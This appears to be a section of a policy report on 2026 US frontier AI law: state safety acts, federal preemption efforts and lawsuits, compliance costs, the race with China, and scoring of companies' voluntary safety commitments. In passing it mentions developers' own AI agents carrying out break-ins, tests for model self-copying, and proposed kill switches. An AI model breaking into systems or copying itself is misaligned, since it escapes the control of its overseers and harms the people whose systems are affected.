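Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". The Business Software Alliance, which had supported the federal draft in June, opposed both auditor laws because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

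### Enforcement so far

Only California could enforce its frontier law, SB 53, in 2026, because the other two states' laws had not taken effect. Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It alleged that the company had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods.

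The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule a company wrote for itself. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant, and OpenAI would have the advantage of having written it. It is unclear whether the attorney general acted on the complaint.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general to publish one on whistleblowers. Both must be anonymized and aggregated, and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public could learn how many incidents companies have reported, but not which companies reported them. New York's first incident report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

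### From the moratorium to the executive order

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws through a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing the laws. States that enforced them anyway would have lost federal funding. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Senator Marsha Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium.

That vote overstates the opposition to preemption. Once it was clear the moratorium would fail, Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. In September Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Still, the moratorium was hard to defend because it offered states no federal protections to replace the ones they would lose.

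House Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but left it out of the final text in December 2025 after opposition from both parties. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) counts the defense bill and the budget bill as the administration's two failed attempts at preemption in 2025.

Trump signed order 14365 the same month. It gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

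- The attorney general was to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force.
- States with such laws would lose some money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund for high-speed internet. The condition covers "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks.
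- Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, and the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission were to look for ways to override state rules.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but Commerce missed its 90-day deadline of 11 March. Its evaluation was still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, and it is unclear whether Commerce has since finished it.

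The task force's future is also uncertain. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a new Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports that the new body will absorb the department's "prior AI Task Force", which is probably the one that challenges state laws. The duties listed in the article don't mention state laws, although coordinating civil enforcement could include challenging them.

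### Why an order cannot override a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties superior to state law. An executive order isn't a federal law, so it can't displace a state law unless Congress has given the president that power. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts AI with airlines and car emissions, where Congress decided by statute that federal rules should replace state ones. Congress has passed no such statute for AI.

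The Justice Department therefore has to persuade a court that a state law violates a rule that already binds the states. The attorney general's memo setting up the task force lists three kinds of argument: that existing federal regulations override the state law, that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that it is otherwise illegal.

Existing federal regulations are a weak basis for challenging the state frontier laws. Even without an explicit preemption clause, a federal law can override a state law if a company can't obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress intended. But no federal statute covers frontier safety, so SB 53 has little to conflict with. In a policy statement proposed in July, the FTC claimed that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information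 Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation, so a court could disagree with it.

The commerce argument rests on court decisions that bar states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade too heavily. SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based, and several of the largest are based in California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although nearly all of those farmers were outside California. After that decision, a state law rarely fails just because it changes what companies do in other states.

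The First Amendment may be a stronger basis for challenging state AI laws. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state had probably violated free speech rights by making social media companies report how they handle hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly compels it to state opinions about its models' dangers. California would reply that a safety framework is factual information about a product, much like a warning label, and that courts give states more freedom to require such disclosures.

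The grant conditions are also open to legal challenge, because Congress can attach conditions to federal money but an agency can add one only if a statute allows it, and Congress created BEAD to expand internet access. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the BEAD condition. A state that needs the money might soften its law anyway, since a court victory could take years.

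### The lawsuits

The Justice Department's first major case concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The law required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and health care to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, arguing that it would have to retrain or constrain its Grok model to match Colorado's views on fairness. It also claimed that Colorado was regulating conduct outside the state.

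Two weeks later, the Justice Department asked to join the case. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly by authorizing discrimination based on race and sex. The law exempted AI that companies use to increase diversity. This argument would not work against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

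No court ruled on the original law, so the administration got no precedent to use in other states. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers and, according to EPIC, removes many safety and testing requirements. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes that Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the 2024 law, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he already favored.

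xAI also sued Minnesota on 27 July over a ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September a federal judge declined to block the law, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day, and it is unclear whether the appeals court has ruled.

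An earlier xAI suit, filed in December 2025, challenges a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. None of the three suits concerns a frontier safety law. The Colorado and Minnesota cases also haven't settled whether existing federal law overrides a state AI law, the question on which the administration most needs a favorable ruling.

### How Congress might divide the work

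Congress could preempt state AI laws with a clear statute. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

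Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would have affected a California law on training data and parts of another on watermarks for AI content. The office also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Fiefia objected even to a temporary freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

This division makes sense because a developer trains a model once for the whole country, while a hospital or employer uses it in a particular state. But many rules affect both development and use. Minnesota's ban covers what people do with an image tool, yet a company that offers one may have to change its model to comply. xAI similarly argued that Colorado's rules on discrimination would force it to retrain Grok. Companies would have a reason to describe every state law they dislike as a rule about development, and courts would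 have to decide each case.

The FRONTIER Act uses a narrower test. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas the bill regulates (risk disclosure, audits and incident reports). Most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require falls within those areas. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois might survive because they fall outside them. The bill also exempts general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing.

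On 19 November Trahan published a summary of her rewrite, which would change this clause to "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would override only weaker state laws. Federal rules on medical privacy already work this way. The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 48 hours.

A federal floor would give the attorneys general most of what they asked for but companies much less of the uniformity they want. At the December panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested that Congress could reduce the differences among state laws by matching the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to go further.

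Some comparisons will be harder than the one between 15 days and 72 hours. A state law might allow ten days to report an incident but cover many accidents that the federal definition leaves out. A developer and an attorney general could then reasonably disagree about which law protects people better. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is unclear who would decide.

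## Does regulation slow American AI development?

A rule can slow a developer by diverting staff and money from its next model or by delaying a release. It can also discourage new firms from entering the market. Most published cost estimates for frontier safety laws count staff time, which is probably one of a large developer's smaller costs.

### What compliance costs a frontier developer

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected an earlier version of SB 53 to cost the state's Justice Department about $2 million a year, mainly for eight staff. It gave no figure for developers' costs.

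In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly under Biden's order. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them "well-resourced". Will Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, divided the hours by 15 and got 333 per company. With only five companies, each would have needed 1,000 hours. Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule, so nobody could compare the estimate with the hours companies actually spent complying.

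Three business groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the CCIA, told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. All of them had reason to give a high figure, but official estimates are unreliable too. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018 and found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

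Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He asked AI chatbots to read the bill and estimate the work. When he had tried the same method on the Commerce Department's rule, Claude's estimate was four times ChatGPT's. He also used the June 2025 version of the bill, which by his account required regular outside audits and barred the release of "unreasonably" risky models. The final law requires no audits, so his estimates may be too high for it.

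The table applies these estimates to a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the fuller duties in all three state frontier laws. It prices each hour at $100.61, the wage for lawyers in a California assessment that Rinehart cites.

| Estimate | Hours in a year | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's rule, divided among 15 companies | 333 | $33,500 | 0.007% |
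| Rinehart, RAISE Act, low, first year | 1,070 | $108,000 | 0.02% |
| Rinehart, RAISE Act, high, first year | 2,810 | $283,000 | 0.06% |
| Wan, Commerce Department's rule, high | Not given | $815,500 | 0.16% |

These wages exclude benefits and office costs, and outside firms charge more. At $395 an hour, the highest contract rate Rinehart quotes, 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million, or 0.22% of revenue. Even ten times the highest hourly estimate in the table would be less than 0.6% of revenue.

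Running more tests, protecting model weights better or paying an auditor may cost a company more than the paperwork. How much of that cost is due to the law depends on what the company was already doing. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that it would "not require many changes" from the current practice of most AI companies. If he is right, the law costs them little. A company that would have to spend heavily to write and follow a safety framework probably hasn't been keeping the promise it made at Seoul.

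Delay could cost far more than staff time. If a new model would raise the company's revenue by a fifth, or $100 million a year, each month of waiting would cost about $8 million in sales, nearly 30 times Rinehart's high estimate at lawyers' wages. The three state laws don't require official approval before release, so a developer would have to wait only if its own assessments weren't ready. The 21-day wait in Senator Mark Warner's testing bill could cost this company almost $6 million per model if the model was otherwise ready to sell.

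*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much larger estimate from Europe, made in 2021, that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites the same percentage and a cost of up to €400,000. The percentage is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay. It was an upper estimate for systems that the Act treats as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, at companies with none of the required processes in place. In addition, €400,000 is 17% of only about €2.4 million, while *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million.

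### How many state laws there are, and whom they bind

State legislatures introduce far more AI bills than they pass. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Mondaq reported more than 1,500 under consideration in 2026.

Estimates of how many state AI bills became law in 2025 vary. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 laws in 38 states. Stanford University counted 150, according to Mondaq, and New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159. The CCIA counted 131, but its data are from early July of that year. People also disagree about what counts as an AI law, since a statute on election advertising may mention deepfakes in one paragraph.

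State AI lawmaking has slowed slightly. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to the New York University count reported in Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states, but he found no simple pattern by party or by how much federal broadband money a state stood to lose. Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) gives a narrower count for the same six months.

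*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 81% of the state AI laws enacted in 2025 contained no mandates for private AI companies. Many of them instead tell state agencies how to use AI. The remaining 19% would be roughly 20 to 30 laws, depending on whose total is used. *The State of State AI 2025* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) reports that only 2.9% of the state bills it sorted by topic concerned frontier and foundation models.

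Only the three frontier laws deal specifically with catastrophic risk. New York's law originally covered companies based on their spending on computation, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law uses California's revenue threshold instead, which removes one of the differences between state laws that companies complain about.

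Frontier developers must also obey laws on other subjects, some of which could be more burdensome than the safety laws. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, with Republican bills more likely to require strong age checks. Tennessee went furthest, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. Engine says the state's law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets people sue for $150,000. If courts read the law as broadly as Engine describes it, it could affect nearly every general-purpose chatbot. A company might have to retrain its model or leave the state, which would cost much more than publishing a safety framework.

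Laws on data centers could slow development even more directly, because developers need somewhere to put the chips that train larger models. Brennen counts 28 data center laws enacted by July 2026, including new oversight in Alabama and limits on cooling water in Idaho. Dozens of cities have paused data center construction. Trump's December 2025 order listed data center infrastructure among the subjects on which federal law should not override state law, so his campaign against state AI laws largely excludes data center laws.

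### Claims about the cost of a patchwork

The CCIA released a new report on state AI laws on 1 December 2026. The group's announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), repeats the complaint about inconsistent rules but doesn't estimate what they cost.

A year earlier, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) did give a figure, claiming that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from economic growth. The article gets that number by taking a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and attributing the whole increase to preemption. This assumes that the economy would gain nothing from AI if state laws remained, although the article predicts only that adoption would slow. The other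 $39 billion depends on an assumption that uniform rules would raise AI use among federal contractors by 20%.

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warn that state rules could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and reduce GDP by up to $53.7 billion by 2030. They started from a think tank's projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would reduce the state's productivity by 1%, then used an economic model to apply that decline to the whole country. The estimated loss therefore depends mainly on the 1% figure, which nobody can check because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The law also targeted discrimination, so its projected effects have little bearing on frontier safety rules.

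The case for relief from differing state laws is stronger for small companies. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that start-ups can't afford a legal team to handle several states' laws, while the largest firms treat the differences as a "manageable cost of doing business". If that is right, the patchwork protects the leading developers from competition more than it slows them down. It could still slow American AI over time, since some of today's leading developers were start-ups a few years ago.

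### What Europe's data protection law did to technology firms

The best evidence on technology regulation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It restricts how organizations use personal data, and violators can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the store probably lost some future hits. The study depends heavily on comparing the store before and after the law, because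 an app made anywhere could have European users, so other changes in the store at the time could explain part of the fall.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared the change in investment in European technology ventures after the law took effect with the change in the United States over the same period. Europe had 17.6% fewer deals a week than the comparison predicted, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. This method removes the effect of anything that affected both markets equally. It exaggerates the damage if investors moved money from Europe to America, because the American figures would then rise as the European ones fell. The results also cover only the first few months, when uncertainty was greatest.

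These studies show that a technology law can reduce entry and investment, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The GDPR applied to two-person app studios as well as to Google, and it restricted the use of data that many of those businesses depended on. The frontier laws put their main duties on a handful of companies and mostly require them to document and disclose what they do. Early in 2025, fewer than ten developers in the world appeared to have trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about a seventh of the usual legal threshold. The number of such developers will grow as computation gets cheaper, and a fixed threshold could eventually cover companies for which a few thousand hours of legal work is a burden.

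The GDPR also seems to have helped large firms against small ones. Just after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, according to Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration*. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose 17%. This supports JD Vance's warning that regulation favors incumbents, at least for laws that apply to firms of all sizes.

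### The race with China

The administration's argument about leadership holds only if regulation slows American companies enough for Chinese ones to catch up. Higher costs for developers are not enough to support it.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend on the measure. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 used ratings from people who compared chatbots' answers, and reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The two results are compatible, since users may not notice a difference that appears on hard mathematics or long programming tasks.

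China narrowed the gap in users' ratings during years when American developers had almost no binding safety duties. State frontier laws can't explain this, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Since August 2023, Chinese developers have needed a government security assessment and registration for many public chatbots. Fortune's article concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" but values its uniformity. China might have advanced faster without these rules, which are largely about political content, but its progress makes it hard to argue that checks before release are fatal to a country's AI industry.

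Neither Epoch's estimate nor Stanford's separates the effect of regulation from the effects of chips, capital and talent. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the difficulty and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". American export controls are also a form of regulation, and by his account they help keep the United States ahead.

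A safety rule's effect on the AI race depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. If American developers had to hold each finished model for a month but kept working on the next one, a seven-month lead in released models would shrink to six months and stay there. A rule that slowed research by 5% would put them about another 18 days behind each year. Disclosure and reporting duties are more likely to cause a one-time delay, while limits on computation or data center construction could cause a lasting slowdown.

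### Whether rules help by raising trust

Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that it speeds up AI development by making customers willing to use AI. More customers mean more revenue, which pays for research. A bank that trusts a government standard may also spend less time doing its own checks on a model.

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The survey presented safety and speed as a trade-off, so the result shows support for regulation but not that regulation would increase use. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries provides more direct evidence about use. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such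 as human oversight or independent checks.

People's behavior offers less support for the argument. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Distrust evidently doesn't keep many people from using a chatbot, though it may matter more to a hospital choosing software for diagnosis. The GDPR was also supposed to increase trust, but Janssen and colleagues' model of the app market predicted that people would use apps about a third less in the long run, mainly because they would have fewer good ones to choose from.

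Business surveys, like polls of the public, are weak evidence when they ask people to predict their own reactions. Crenshaw and Richards report that one third of small business owners said they would use less AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. Most of those owners had never had to follow such laws, so they were guessing how they would react, much as people in the Melbourne survey were guessing about their own trust.

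### What would settle the question

Researchers can now start to compare investment and release dates before and after SB 53 took effect. The time between the end of a model's training and its release is a more useful measure than the release date alone, which also depends on how long training took, but researchers would need companies' internal dates to calculate it. They could also check whether investors became less willing to fund companies close to the legal thresholds.

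The comparison will be difficult because California's law covers every major developer, which leaves no similar group outside it. Developers have also had other reasons to slow down in 2026, including break-ins by their own AI agents, so a delayed release this autumn might have nothing to do with the law.

Differences in release dates between places would be easier to interpret. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after their American release, and blamed a European competition law. If a developer released a model in Texas but withheld it from Californians until its safety report was ready, the time between the two releases would directly measure the delay.

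Researchers could also look for a cluster of models trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, the legal threshold. Economists study taxes this way, since people who want to avoid a higher rate often report incomes just below the point where it begins. A cluster would suggest that developers were limiting their training to avoid the law. If developers instead keep passing the threshold, they presumably would rather accept the legal duties than train a weaker model.

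## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

At the end of 2024, outsiders could confirm from public documents that companies had done about half of what they promised the Biden White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did much better than average. All six signatories of the 2026 accord have published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, though outside reviewers find them vague about when a company must act. In 2025, Google launched a leading model about three months before it published a full safety report.

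### How researchers scored the 2023 commitments

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, seven indicators cover public reporting and two cover rewards for finding flaws. The researchers scored 16 companies, giving each a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met.

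The researchers counted only what companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They searched by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search service. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Amazon earned a point for internal red-teaming because it had described how its staff tested its models. It got no point for covering all the risks in the text, because the researchers found no sign that it had tested whether a model could copy itself. It also got no point for reporting results, because it had published only its methods.

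Two of the authors scored all 480 pairs separately. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and settled the other 117 in discussion with their colleagues. They call the 75.6% rate "substantial agreement", but scoring by coin toss would produce agreement about half the time, so the rate is only about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. For example, it is hard to say when a company has "empowered" its trust and safety team. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little, including OpenAI's lead over Anthropic of one indicator, or 3.3 percentage points.

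### The scores

The 16 companies averaged 53.3%, with a median of 50%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple came last with four (13.3%). Apple joined only five months before the cutoff, while every other company had more than 15 months to publish something.

Six of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. They scored 74.4% on average, against 40.7% for the other ten. Membership itself could earn a company two points for sharing information, but that explains at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. The members also trained more powerful models than most of the others, and the commitments deal mainly with such models. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues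 suspect that the commitments fitted the July signers' businesses better.

Five of the accord's six signatories appear in the study. xAI does not, because it never made the 2023 commitments.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Protecting model weights | Rewards for finding flaws | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
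| Google | 76.7% | 67% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 67% | 0% | 50% | 71% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 86% |

### Two averages for the protection of model weights

Companies scored lowest on securing their model weights. The researchers looked for evidence that a company stored its weights securely, had a program to detect disloyal insiders, and gave access only to staff who needed it. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but the main text gives 22.9%.

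The 16 companies could each earn one point on each of three indicators, for a total of 48 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other 11 companies earned none. Together they earned eight points, or 16.7% of the total, which matches the abstract.

The higher figure includes three points for Palantir. In the appendix, the researchers gave it all three by default because, to their knowledge, it was not a frontier developer. That brings the total to 11 of 48 points, or 22.9%. The lower average is the better guide because Palantir's points don't reflect any security work. Excluding Palantir gives 8/45, or 17.8%. The default points matter much less to the study's overall average, which would be 52.7% without them.

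The 17% figure doesn't show that most companies left their weights unprotected. Publishing a detailed description of a company's defenses also helps thieves, and none of the 16 companies had promised to do it. The paper accepts this but points out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. Most companies could evidently have disclosed more than they did.

### What missing evidence shows

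The same problem affects most of the study. For example, the companies promised to share information about dangers with governments, but they could do so in private. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, though others may have briefed officials without telling the public.

Missing evidence is a much stronger sign of a broken commitment when the commitment was to publish, as with public reporting. Companies averaged 64% on that commitment. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers, and only five published the results of adversarial tests. The standard for safety evaluations was fairly strict. Nvidia had published some results but got no point because none concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear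 weapons.

Rewards for finding flaws are similar, since people must know about a reward to claim it. Half of the companies scored zero on that commitment.

A missing report still isn't always a breach, because the commitments covered only models above a certain level of capability. That level was originally the industry's best existing model, but for companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed it to the company's own best existing model. A company didn't have to report on a flagship model that wasn't above the level that applied to that company.

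The scores can also be too high. The commitment on labeling AI-generated content has the highest average, 92.2%. Fourteen companies got full marks on it, many of them because they made no images or audio. Anthropic and Nvidia each gained four points this way, one on each of four indicators. Without those indicators, Anthropic's overall score falls from 80% to 76.9% and Nvidia's from 50% to 42.3%. The eight companies that did make images or audio averaged about 84%, so this commitment would still have the highest average if only they were counted.

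The researchers gave a company credit for a helpful step even if another of its actions worked against that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. On a yes-or-no indicator, a company with two testers also earns the same point as one with two hundred.

Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI had already published findings from red-team tests of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it committed to such testing. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need similar companies that had not made them, but almost every large American developer had. The study therefore measures how closely the companies' public conduct matched the commitments, whatever the cause.

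In an earlier check, MIT Technology Review used a different method, asking the first seven companies in 2024 what they had done to meet their commitments. All but Inflection answered. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues say these findings largely agree with theirs.

All of these scores are out of date because the evidence behind them is almost two years old. Meta, for example, has since extended its rewards for finding flaws to include flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

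### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because one only has to see whether the document exists. The UK government lists the signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, when the frameworks were due. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which companies have published a framework.

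In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. That leaves 12 of the 20 signatories, which matches the number of companies with published policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The 12 include all six companies behind the 2026 accord.

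Sixty percent of the signatories kept this part of the promise, and the large American developers did better than the rest. Of the companies that made both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, only Inflection had not published a framework or anything similar. But publication is a minimal requirement, and METR warns that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing it.

### Independent safety grades

The best-known assessment of what the frameworks contain is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

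Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. The institute didn't grade Nvidia. The best grade for a safety framework was a B-, and no company got more than a D+ for plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

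The panel judged how safe a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. For example, it criticized Anthropic's military work, although none of the eight White House commitments mentions military work. A company that promised little could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

The panel's comments on frameworks bear more directly on the Seoul commitments. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers described a persistent gap between what companies published and what they did, and wrote that companies still lacked measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but the institute still found "weak teeth". Reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without top executives' agreement.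 At OpenAI, executives could overrule the company's safety advisers.

More seriously, the panel saw no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. If the panel is right, xAI has a written framework but no way to keep its Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Reviewers also found that four developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, so a company may now be complying with a framework that requires less than its earlier one.

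The grades warrant caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. By contrast, Wang and colleagues published their rate of agreement and a justification for each score.

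The institute also sends companies a survey, and the panel has less evidence when companies don't answer. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time in 2025. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

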